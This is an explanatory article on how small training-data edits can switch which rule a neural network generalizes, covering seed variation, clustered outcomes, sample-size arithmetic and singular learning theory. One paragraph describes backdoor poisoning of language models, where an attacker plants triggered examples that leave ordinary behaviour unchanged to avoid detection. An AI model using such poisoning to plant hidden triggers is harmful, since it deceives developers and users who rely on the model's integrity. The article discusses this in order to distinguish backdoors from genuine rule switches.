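# Small training-data changes that switch which behaviour a model generalizes

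## Shifting a behaviour and switching it

A set of training examples usually fits more than one rule, so two machine-learning models can follow different rules, agree on every training example, and still give different answers to new kinds of input. This matters for data curation, which means choosing, removing, adding, weighting or rewriting training data. A small edit that changes what a model does may have strengthened or weakened an existing behaviour, or it may have made the model follow a different rule. These two cases call for different forecasts. Much of the research on them uses small networks, where hundreds of training runs are practical.

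### Training, seeds and tests

A neural network computes its output from a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the correct answers, computes a penalty called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the aim as finding a function f that makes R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] small. Here X is an input, Y is its correct answer and ℓ is the loss. E averages over the distribution that the training examples come from, so inputs from outside that distribution do not affect R(f).

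Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words in a huge, general collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set, sometimes only a few hundred examples, to fit it to a task or a style of answering.

Every training run also involves random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so researchers can train repeatedly on identical data and change only the seed. The order alone can affect how a model generalizes. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), image models started fine-tuning from identical pretrained weights and differed only in how the examples were grouped into batches. In two of the set-ups, most runs did well on three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two of the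 five runs in each did much worse on all three.

An in-distribution (ID) test uses new examples drawn the same way as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses inputs of a kind absent from training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once position no longer matched the label, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about their shape.

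### Why the data can leave the rule open

In an invented example, a classifier trains on red circles, labelled A, and blue squares, labelled B. "Red means A" and "round means A" both score 100%. Each is a solution, or rule, meaning a way of mapping inputs to outputs that a trained model can implement. Both solutions give the same answer on red circles and blue squares, so these data are ambiguous, and adding more of them will not help to choose between the two. An ID test cannot distinguish them either. A blue circle can, because the colour rule labels it B and the shape rule labels it A.

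If the blue circle is kept out of training, it is an OOD test that shows which rule the model follows. If it is added to training with the label A, it becomes a contrary example, which the shape rule classifies correctly and the colour rule does not. A classifier that uses only colour then has a higher training loss, but the network could still keep the colour rule and memorize one exception.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran a real version of this experiment in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They trained networks on images in which colour, shape, scale and orientation predicted the label equally well, then tested them on images in which these cues no longer matched. All three network designs relied on colour far more than on any other cue. In two of them, accuracy was close to 100% when colour was treated as the correct label and 33%, which is chance for three classes, when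 any other cue was. Results varied little across ten random starts. When the researchers removed colour from the set of predictive cues, the networks relied on scale instead.

When the training data fit more than one rule, something else determines which rule the model learns, such as the network's design, the training algorithm or the seed. The result may be the same in nearly every training run.

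In other cases the seed has a large effect. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on ID tests. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the seed, and on the usual ImageNet test the copies averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and the ordinary score barely predicted which copies would do well. This variation is wide, but it isn't evidence of distinct rules unless the results cluster.

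### What an observer would measure

Suppose a curator adds blue circles labelled A to the invented training set, at doses from zero to 5% of the data, and trains 50 models at each dose. For each model, the curator records how many unseen blue circles the model labels A. Plotting that number against the dose gives a dose-response curve.

A shift is a change in behaviour roughly proportional to the change in data. The curve climbs gently, and the 50 models at any one dose form a single tight cluster. A switch is a change from one solution to another. The curve stays nearly flat and then rises steeply around some dose, called the threshold, or the 50 models form a bimodal distribution, with one cluster near 0%, another near 100%, and few models in between.

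The clearest examples of such clusters come from grammar. To turn a statement into a question, English moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. For many sentences, a cruder rule, moving whichever auxiliary comes first, gives the same result. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the crude rule puts "doesn't" at the front. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models on question examples that fitted both rules. They varied the rest of the training data and ran 50 seeds for each version. Every model was perfect on the ID test. On sentences that separate the rules, the models whose training settled ended at either 0% or 100%. Other runs swung between the rules, and the two clusters were clear only after the researchers set those runs aside.

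Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a similar pattern in 270 small models that judged strings of brackets. The training data were consistent with two rules, "equal numbers of opening and closing brackets" and "properly nested". Most models followed one of these rules on the OOD test, but a third group judged strings by the first symbol alone, a rule that could not have solved the training task. A test built to separate two rules can therefore reveal a third that nobody had listed.

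### How an average hides a switch

If 25 of the 50 models label every blue circle A and the other 25 label none of them A, the average is 50%, even though no model labels half of them A. Each model follows one rule or the other, and only the proportion of models following each rule changes with the dose. A curator who sees only the averages could watch them rise smoothly from dose to dose and wrongly conclude that the models were gradually relying more on shape.

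Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) documented this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, using 80 seeds per setting. In the question task, they varied the share of sentences that favour the correct grammatical rule. Average OOD accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80% when that share reached 10%, but at that share some runs still scored 0% while others scored between 80% and 100%. Even at a share of 100%, a few runs learned the crude rule. The distribution of scores also depended on the number of layers. With three layers, the runs formed a single cluster around 70% because the models applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs reached 100% and some scored 0%, so an average of 70% could come from either distribution.

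The same researchers took a larger language model, with half a billion parameters, reset its final layers at random and retrained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most of the 80 runs scored near zero because they never produced an answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one still near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20% exam questions, all 80 runs scored around or above the guessing level. This result fits the idea of competing rules less closely, because the low-scoring runs had failed to learn something rather than learned an alternative. It does show that a data mixture can change the odds of an outcome that each run either reaches or misses.

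A single run can jump from one rule to another while the share of runs following each rule changes gradually, so a claim that behaviour "switches" should specify whether it describes single runs or the share. Reporting both individual results and the share removes the ambiguity but takes many runs. If one run in five reaches the rarer solution, an experiment with three seeds will miss it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and one with twenty seeds will miss it about once in a hundred.

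It is much less certain how often large language models behave this way. The grammar and bracket experiments used small models and artificial data, and the three papers have overlapping authors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, cites comparisons across random seeds in which language models mostly acquired capabilities at similar stages of training, although some runs differed a good deal.

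### Three things that resemble a switch

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is in the input, typically because someone has planted poisoned examples in the training data. The new behaviour is added alongside the old one, though it can look like a switch because it goes from absent to reliable. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who wants the model's ordinary behaviour to stay unchanged so that nobody notices. In one of the paper's experiments, models changed from English to German after the trigger and continued in English without it. In the invented example, a backdoored classifier would still go by colour except when a yellow dot appears in the corner. Testing it on blue circles without the dot would show that the colour rule was still in place.

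A scoring method can also manufacture a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, and the arithmetic is the same when the thing that grows is the amount of data. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability p^L. Steady progress on single tokens then looks like this under a score that counts only perfect answers:

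| Chance that each token is right | 5-token answer perfect | 20-token answer perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

There was no breakthrough, although the last column appears to show one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the sudden abilities claimed for one large benchmark appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which both have this kind of cut-off.

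Their objection explains many reported jumps but not the clusters described above. Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis with the loss, which has no cut-off, and the runs still fell into separate groups. For the mixture with 10% exam questions, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). In some settings, groups showed up in the loss but not in accuracy. Barez and colleagues also conclude that the choice of score explains some sudden changes but not others. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), recommends checking any claimed jump with a continuous score and on easier and harder parts of the test separately, since pooling them can also create a false threshold.

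The third source of confusion is ordinary variation between seeds. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points in test accuracy, which could pass for a real effect in a comparison of two runs. Nearly all of that difference was luck with the particular test images. The best quarter of runs on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Jordan also found that this result doesn't hold when the test data differ in kind from the training data, which is where competing rules lead to different behaviour.

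Small language models can be noisier still. In *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a Turkish model with 151 million parameters was trained on identical data with three different seeds, and the resulting models failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials on one test. This spread was as large as the one between different data recipes, and the paper concludes that two seeds are too few to distinguish a recipe's effect from chance at this scale. Three are also too few to show whether the runs form one broad cluster or two narrow ones. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its fine-tuning with new seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the usually quoted error bar, which covers only the sampling of test questions.

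### What this means for someone curating data

If every effect of training data were a shift, small curation mistakes would matter little. If 1,000 examples of some kind raised the rate of a behaviour by one percentage point, ten of them would raise it by a hundredth of a point, and a curator could ignore them. The curator could also measure the effects of two small amounts of data and extrapolate linearly to predict the effect of ten times as much.

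A switch makes it unsafe to extrapolate from small trials or to dismiss a few examples as negligible. If the threshold for the blue circles lies at 1% of the training set, trials at 0.1% and 0.2% show no effect, and a forecast for 2% based on them is badly wrong. Near the threshold, a handful of examples may change which rule the model learns. Barez and colleagues describe the equivalent problem with model size, where researchers can predict a large model's overall loss from smaller runs, but the same method fails for individual capabilities because of abrupt transitions. The usual safeguard, an in-distribution (ID) test, does not help much either, because the model scores 100% on red circles and blue squares on both sides of the threshold.

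## Testing whether the training data leave more than one rule open

A curator who suspects that several rules fit the training data can test this by experiment. The curator first writes down each candidate rule precisely enough to work out its answer to any input, then builds an out-of-distribution (OOD) test from inputs on which those answers differ. The next step is to train many models on the same data with different seeds and plot every model's score, not just the average.

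The plot is easiest to read when the rules disagree on every test item. A model then scores 100% if it follows one rule, 0% if it follows the other, and somewhere in between if it guesses. A score of 0% is therefore good evidence that the model follows a rule, because guessing would get some items right. On the question task from the previous section, a model that follows neither rule scores about 25%.

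In an early study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times with different random seeds to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test items. But their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on harder items that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "the doctor visited the lawyer" (it doesn't). The training data had clearly left open how to treat word order, which the ordinary test items did not reveal. The range alone does not show whether the models formed clusters.

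### Two grammar tasks

Qin and colleagues ran the whole procedure on two grammar tasks. Their models were transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with four or six layers and a 72-word vocabulary.

For question formation, the researchers call the crude first-auxiliary rule linear and the correct rule hierarchical. They kept the question examples in the training set fixed and varied those for a second task, in which the model repeats a statement word for word. Some of these statements were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". Others were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move".

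Copying a statement involves no choice of auxiliary, so none of the copied statements contradicts the linear rule for questions, yet they determined which rule the models learned. When the training set had no centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the hierarchical rule, whether or not the set had right-branching statements. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Every run scored 100% on the ID test in both cases. Qin and colleagues argue that a model can predict the verb in a right-branching sentence from the words next to it, but in a centre-embedded sentence it must track which subject belongs to which verb.

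The researchers then mixed the two kinds, keeping 50,000 questions and 50,000 copied statements. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, the runs that settled split into the two clusters described earlier. Making even 1% of the statements right-branching, or 500 sentences in a training set of 100,000, sharply lowered the median score. A median can exaggerate such an effect, because it can fall from 100% to 0% when the share of runs that follow the hierarchical rule falls only from 55% to 45%.

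At the opposite end of the range, a small number of centre-embedded statements, which normally favour the hierarchical rule, helped the models settle on the linear one. With 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded statements, the models consistently scored 0%, which means that they followed the linear rule. Without those 500 centre-embedded statements, they scored about 25% and followed neither rule.

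The second task, tense inflection, turns a past-tense sentence into the present. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with the zebra ("smiles"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("smile"). The researchers could put centre-embedded sentences into this task itself, because both rules give the same answer when the nouns are both singular or both plural. They varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95% and kept the total fixed.

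At 5%, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching OOD sentences, leaning towards the linear rule, but close to chance on centre-embedded ones, where they followed no clear rule. By 50%, most seeds did well on both. A single pooled score would have hidden the difference at 5%.

### Runs that never settle

To measure how much a run swings between the rules, Qin and colleagues used total variation, the average change in OOD accuracy from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next:

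TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|

Acc_t is the accuracy at checkpoint t, and |T| is the number of checkpoints. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps in runs of 300,000 steps, so |T| is about 150. If accuracy climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there, the total variation is about 0.7 percentage points (100/150). If accuracy changes by 30 points at every checkpoint, the total variation is 30 points.

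In all five mixtures of copied statements, the runs with low total variation finished at 0% or 100%. Low total variation does not guarantee this, because a run that stayed at 60% would have a total variation of zero. The mixture affected how many runs settled and which rule they settled on. Runs were least stable when the mixture had substantial amounts of both kinds of sentence.

A forecast has to include the unstable runs, since a curator who trains one model may well get an unstable one. A more useful report would give the shares of runs that are linear, hierarchical and unsettled. Testing too early can also hide a second rule. On the original version of the question data, every run scored 0% at about the point where the training loss levelled off, and some scores rose only much later, a delay related to grokking. A researcher who stopped at that point would have found only linear models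 and concluded that the data left just one rule open.

The presence of centre-embedded sentences, which the researchers call complexity, largely determined which rule the models adopted. Whether the models adopted any general rule depended on diversity, the researchers' term for the number of different sentence structures in the data. The researchers counted structures as syntax trees, so two sentences with different words but the same grammar count once. Using only centre-embedded statements, they varied the number of trees and recorded the share of runs that ended above 95% or below 5%.

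With fewer than five trees, training was stable but the models did not consistently follow one rule. Models that had copied a single structure were highly accurate on out-of-distribution sentences with that structure or a similar one, but their accuracy fell to about 25% on very different ones. They had memorized the hierarchical answer for familiar structures. Training was unstable with about 5 to 20 trees. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

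The same three stages appeared in the mixture with 99% right-branching statements, where the researchers varied only the structures of the centre-embedded 1%. When those 500 sentences had many different structures, the models settled on the linear rule, and when they had few, the models memorized. For a curator, this means that the effect of a set of examples can depend on how varied their structures are as well as on how many examples there are.

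### Random outcomes that look like sudden emergence

Clustered scores can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the scores split into a low cluster and a high one. The most common score jumped at a certain size, as in published reports of emergent abilities. Over the same range, the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, apart from one abrupt step between two and three layers.

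On a counting task, the researchers saw a sudden breakthrough when they followed one seed number across model sizes, but steady improvement when they followed another. The starting weights a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another, so each curve is in effect a series of independent draws. It jumps when one draw comes from the low cluster and the next from the high one.

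Some of the abruptness is real. One-layer models never learned to count beyond their training length, however wide the researchers made them, so the task requires a minimum model size. Just above that minimum, success is possible but may still be uncommon. A plot with one run per size usually shows the jump at a larger size, where success is more likely than failure, and readers can easily mistake that size for the minimum.

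The counting task also produced an average accuracy that fell and then rose as the models got wider. Among the successful runs, accuracy improved steadily with width, and the average dipped only because fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths. A curator who plots average behaviour against the amount of added data could run into the same problem. An addition that seems to make the model slightly worse may only reduce the share of runs that learn the general rule, without harming performance in the runs that do learn it.

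### How the model affects which rule the data favour

In the grammar experiments, researchers found which rule a mixture favours by trying it. For a simpler task, Ye, Fu and colleagues derived the answer mathematically in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2026). The model is given a graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. It must decide for every pair of nodes whether a chain of links joins them.

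A two-layer transformer trained to predict which nodes are connected in random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on new random graphs. It got almost none right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate groups of ten with every node in a group linked to every other. According to the analysis, the training data had favoured a heuristic based on link counts, which treats two nodes with many links as probably connected. This works on typical random graphs but fails on the two fully linked groups, where every node has many links but no path to the other group.

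An exact solution also exists. Let A be a table with a 1 for every pair of linked nodes and for each node paired with itself. The entries of its kth power, A^k, count the walks of k steps between each pair of nodes, so a non-zero entry means that a path of at most k links connects the pair. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this calculation for paths of up to 3^L links and, if its weights are non-negative, no further. With two layers the limit is nine links, the length of a ten-node chain, so the failure on chains did not come from a lack of capacity.

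The proof divides the simplified network's weights into a part that passes information along links and a part that pools link counts from the whole graph. During training, the two parts respond differently to different graphs:

- A graph in separate pieces tends to weaken the link-count part, which wrongly joins nodes in different pieces.
- A connected graph with some nodes more than 3^L links apart strengthens the link-count part. The exact calculation cannot reach those pairs, and "connected" is the correct answer.

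With enough graphs of the second kind, the heuristic persists. Ye and colleagues therefore removed every graph with a path longer than nine links from the training data, and an ordinary two-layer transformer then generalized to the two chains. In the simplified network, a small share of over-long graphs did no harm. But one-layer models, whose limit is three links, failed on three-link chains when the cut went too far and left no training graph with a path longer than two links.

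These over-long graphs are labelled correctly, but training on them discourages the correct algorithm in a network with too few layers to apply it to them. A graph with a 12-link path has this effect in a two-layer network but not in a three-layer one, which can handle paths of up to 27 links. So a curator cannot always tell from an example alone which rule it supports.

Depth can even reverse the effect of a change in the data. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to judge whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The models could take a shortcut by checking only the largest number. The researchers varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer and ran 30 seeds per setting. The table shows how many runs reached a perfect score on a test where the shortcut always fails.

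| Training examples on which the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Cutting the examples that contradict the shortcut from half of the data to a tenth stopped the smaller model from learning the true rule but led the larger model to usually learn it. Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger model learns the shortcut quickly, and that the examples it still gets wrong then dominate the weight updates. Their measurements fit this explanation but do not establish cause.

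The count also includes runs that reached a perfect score and later lost it. With a stronger setting for weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, 21 of the 30 larger models reached a perfect score at the 90% level, but 15 of those fell back towards the shortcut. The share of successful runs would be 70% if reaching a perfect score is enough, or 20% if the model must also keep it.

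Experiments with natural text have produced weaker effects. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained language models on Wikipedia text in two stages of 50 million tokens each. In one version, half of the first-stage data came from a corpus enriched with sentences that support the hierarchical rule for verb agreement. In the other, they filtered such sentences out. The second stage was always filtered English. On a test where guessing scores 50%, the enriched first stage raised the average score from 56.0% to 61.5% when that stage was in English and from 52.8% to 54.5% when it was in German. An average over seeds can't show whether the runs formed clusters, but a gain of less than six points from such a large change in the data looks much more like a shift than like the jumps that 500 sentences caused in the grammar tasks.

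### How many runs a claim needs

If 30% of runs reach the general rule, the chance that three seeds all miss it is 0.7³, or about 34%. Getting that chance below 5% takes nine seeds (0.7⁹ ≈ 4%).

When none of Qin and colleagues' 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule, the true rate could still have been as high as about 6%, because at that rate all 50 seeds would miss the rule roughly 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). The outcome is therefore rare if it happens at all, but the result doesn't rule it out. With none out of 30, as in one cell of the table above, the limit is nearly 10%.

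Showing that a change in the data altered the share of runs takes many more. Let p₁ be the share before the change, p₂ the share after it and p̄ their average. The standard formula for the number of runs needed in each arm of the comparison is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). A rise from 30% to 50% requires about 93 runs per arm, or 186 in total. Other cases that start from 30% compare as follows:

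| Share after the change | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 35% | 1,377 |
| 40% | 356 |
| 50% | 93 |
| 70% | 24 |
| 90% | 10 |

The formula is an approximation and is rough in the last row. A large change in the share takes few runs to detect, but a modest one takes more runs than are practical in almost any experiment that involves training a language model. By this standard, 30 runs are easily enough to confirm Chou and Hoang's rise from 0 to 23 runs. In their two-layer models at the 90% level, one attention head gave 16 successes and two heads gave 23, a difference too small for 30 runs to confirm.

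A claim that the results form two clusters needs its own test. Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test to their sets of 80 runs. It finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the observed scores and measures the largest difference between the two. With five or ten runs, a gap in the middle of the plot could easily be chance.

### Unlisted rules and large models

The procedure finds only the rules that someone thought to test. A score between 0% and 100% may come from a rule that nobody listed, like the first-symbol rule in the bracket experiments, and looking at each model's answers item by item can reveal it. A rule that agrees with one of the candidates on every test item will go undetected. A good result on one OOD test is also weak evidence of a good result on another. When D'Amour and colleagues compared models with equal ID scores, performance on one demanding test often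 had little correlation with performance on another.

Inspecting a model's internals may eventually reduce the need for purpose-built tests. Li and colleagues examined 79 question-formation models, all with perfect scores on the in-distribution test, and found that an attention pattern on ordinary inputs predicted which models would apply the hierarchical rule to unfamiliar inputs. Disabling the parts of the network that produced the pattern didn't change the models' out-of-distribution behaviour, so the pattern predicted the rule without causing it. The researchers could check this prediction only because they already knew the two rules and had a test to distinguish them.

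The larger obstacle is cost, which is why researchers rarely pretrain a large model more than once. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most of its models and cites comparisons at 1 to 8 billion parameters that ran each method only once. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed pretraining, used one seed per configuration and spent the money saved on tuning.

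*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the main public collection of repeated runs. It has ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and computing costs limited the largest to 410 million parameters. Average benchmark scores were similar across seeds, except in two runs where the loss spiked suddenly. On individual questions, however, agreement between two seeds of the same size was only about halfway between chance and perfect. That disagreement does not by itself indicate competing rules.

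Repeating only the fine-tuning of one pretrained model takes less compute than repeating the pretraining as well. McCoy and colleagues found wide variation this way, but the method can miss variation that comes from pretraining. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), researchers pretrained 278 models that differed only in their seeds and fine-tuned each one on the same task. Only some generalized beyond the fine-tuning data, and neither the pretraining loss nor the in-distribution score predicted which ones would.

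The researchers then fine-tuned seven of these models 14 times each. Models that had generalized well or badly did so again, and only those near the boundary between the two varied much. A curator who fine-tuned one of the bad models 14 times would see 14 failures and might conclude that the data rule out the general solution, even though a model with a different pretraining seed would have learned it from the same data.

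In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reduced the compute needed in another way, by running ten data experiments within a single pretraining run of a model with up to 2.7 billion parameters. They found negligible interference between the experiments. However, all ten share the same starting weights and data order, so each gives only one result and can't show how often a different seed would change it.

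## Why a few examples can tip the choice between rules

In the grammar experiments, 500 sentences in a training set of 100,000 could change how the models generalized. One possible explanation is singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, including neural networks, in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. The theory ranks competing rules by how well they fit the training data and how precisely the weights must be set to implement them. It describes an idealized Bayesian learner, and researchers disagree about how closely ordinary training resembles one.

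### Loss and complexity

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, and updates it on the training data to get a posterior. If L(w) is the average loss over n examples at weights w, the posterior density at w is proportional to φ(w)e^(−nL(w)), where φ is the prior. The loss on each example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, measured in nats.

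Many settings of the weights implement the same rule, so a rule occupies a region of weight space. The posterior probability of a region U is proportional to

Z(U) = ∫_U φ(w) e^(−nL(w)) dw

The free energy of the region is F = −ln Z(U), so a low free energy means a high probability.

A rough approximation of the integral shows what matters. Let w* be the best setting in the region. A setting whose average loss is higher by ε counts for e^(−nε) as much as w*, which is negligible unless ε is around 1/n or smaller. Z is therefore roughly e^(−nL(w*)) times the volume of settings whose loss is within 1/n of the best. For small ε, the volume of settings within ε of the best shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Putting 1/n in place of ε gives a volume proportional to n^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives

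F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The LLC, written λ, measures how precisely a solution's weights must be set. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe it as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the permitted excess loss halves. In a model with d weights that must all be set precisely and independently, λ is d/2. If two weights affect the output only through their sum, an error in one can cancel an error in the other, so the pair adds 1/2 to λ instead of 1. Two solutions in the same network can therefore have very different LLCs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that simplicity in this theory means a smaller LLC, not fewer parameters.

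For two solutions A and B, subtracting the free energies gives the log odds:

ln [p(A)/p(B)] ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) ln n

On ambiguous data, both solutions have the same loss, so only the LLC term distinguishes them, and it favours the simpler solution, A. If B gets a contrary example right and A gets it wrong, the loss term lowers the log odds of A over B by a fixed number of nats, however large the training set is. The LLC term grows only with the logarithm of the training set size n, so a few contrary examples can outweigh it.

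### An illustrative case

In an invented case, a shortcut has λ = 20, the general rule has λ = 30, and the training set has n = 10,000 examples. On each contrary example, the shortcut gives the correct answer a probability of 1%, a loss of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, while the general rule's loss is almost zero. With no contrary examples, the shortcut's advantage is 10 × ln 10,000 ≈ 92 nats, or odds of 10^40 to 1. Each contrary example divides those odds by 100.

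| Contrary examples | Odds, shortcut to general rule | Posterior probability of the general rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^40 to 1 | practically 0 |
| 15 | 10^10 to 1 | practically 0 |
| 19 | 100 to 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 21 | 1 to 100 | 99% |
| 25 | 1 to 10^10 | practically 100% |

The two rules are equally likely at 20 contrary examples, or 0.2% of the data. If training drew a network at random from the posterior, the share of runs that follow the general rule would rise from 1% with 19 contrary examples to 99% with 21, and each run would follow one rule or the other.

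In general, the break-even number is (λ_B − λ_A) ln n / c, where c is the loss in nats on one contrary example. Raising n from 10,000 to 100 million doubles the logarithm and therefore doubles the break-even number to 40, which is 0.00004% of the data. In this account, adding ambiguous examples strengthens the simpler rule, but very slowly. The loss per contrary example matters more. A less confident shortcut that gave the correct answer a 50% chance would lose only 0.7 nats each time, which would raise the break-even number at n = 10,000 to about 133.

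The formula is an approximation for large n that leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior. A few nats from these terms would move the threshold here by one or two examples in either direction. The formula also assumes each LLC is fixed, although changing the data can change the LLC of both solutions.

### Memorized exceptions

A network can also keep the shortcut and memorize the contrary examples. This keeps the loss low but raises λ, because the weights have to encode the exceptions as well as the shortcut. Suppose that each memorized exception adds 0.25 to the LLC in the invented case. At n = 10,000, this adds a penalty of 0.25 × 9.2 ≈ 2.3 nats, half the penalty for getting the example wrong. The shortcut with k memorized exceptions has an LLC of 20 + 0.25k, so it ties with the general rule at 40 contrary examples instead of 20. A similar comparison underlies the "circuit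 efficiency" explanation of grokking, in which a network stops relying on memorized answers late in training.

How much an exception adds to the LLC probably depends on the other exceptions. If fifty contrary examples have the same form, the model might handle all of them with one small change, and the fiftieth would add almost nothing. Fifty unrelated exceptions would be harder to handle this way. This would fit Qin and colleagues' finding that varied sentence structures favoured a general rule over memorizing. Nobody measured the LLC in that experiment, so the connection is a guess.

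### Changing the odds without contrary examples

Because the log odds depend on the LLCs as well as the losses, a curator could in principle change which rule is more probable by using examples that both rules classify identically. Wang and Murfet tested this idea on Li and colleagues' bracket task.

Both rules that fit the training data can be stated with a running count that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. Equal-Count requires only that the count end at zero, and Nested also requires that it never fall below zero. Strings that satisfy only Equal-Count, such as "))((", appear only in the out-of-distribution test, where a model scores 1 if it rejects them all (Nested) and 0 if it accepts them all (Equal-Count). Strings have up to 40 brackets. The training set had 200,000 distinct strings, half of them valid, and each model went through it five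 times.

Researchers estimate the LLC of a trained network by sampling weights near the trained ones and recording how far the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

Here β controls how far the samples can be from w*. If the loss hardly rises at those samples, many nearby weight settings fit the data almost equally well, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) is low.

Wang and Murfet also used these samples to compute susceptibilities. The susceptibility of an example x estimates how giving x slightly more weight in the training data would change a quantity measured on the sampled weights. When that quantity is the rise in loss, which determines the LLC, the formula is

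χ_x = −Cov[L(w) − L(w*), ℓ_x(w) − L(w)]

where ℓ_x is the loss on x and the covariance runs over the samples. The method is related to influence functions, but those usually estimate an effect on a prediction, whereas here the target is the complexity of a solution. To make one solution more likely, a curator looks for examples with a large gap between their susceptibilities at the two solutions. Under simplifying assumptions, the best small change to the data gives each example extra weight in proportion to that gap.

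The researchers measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' models. They then compared the three models with the highest OOD accuracy, which roughly followed Nested, with the three lowest, which followed Equal-Count. Two types of string stood out, and both rules reject all strings of either type. "Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and their running count is below zero at least as often as above it. From the susceptibilities, the researchers predicted that adding almost nested strings would raise the LLC of Nested, and that adding almost equal strings would raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

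The researchers generated more strings of each type, changed the training set, and trained 100 new models on each version, one for each pairing of ten starting-weight seeds with ten data orders.

| Training set | Strings removed | Strings added | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | 36,600 random invalid strings | 18,300 new strings, two copies each | 0.004 |
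| Almost equal | 67,100 random invalid strings | 19,000 new strings, four copies each | 0.497 |

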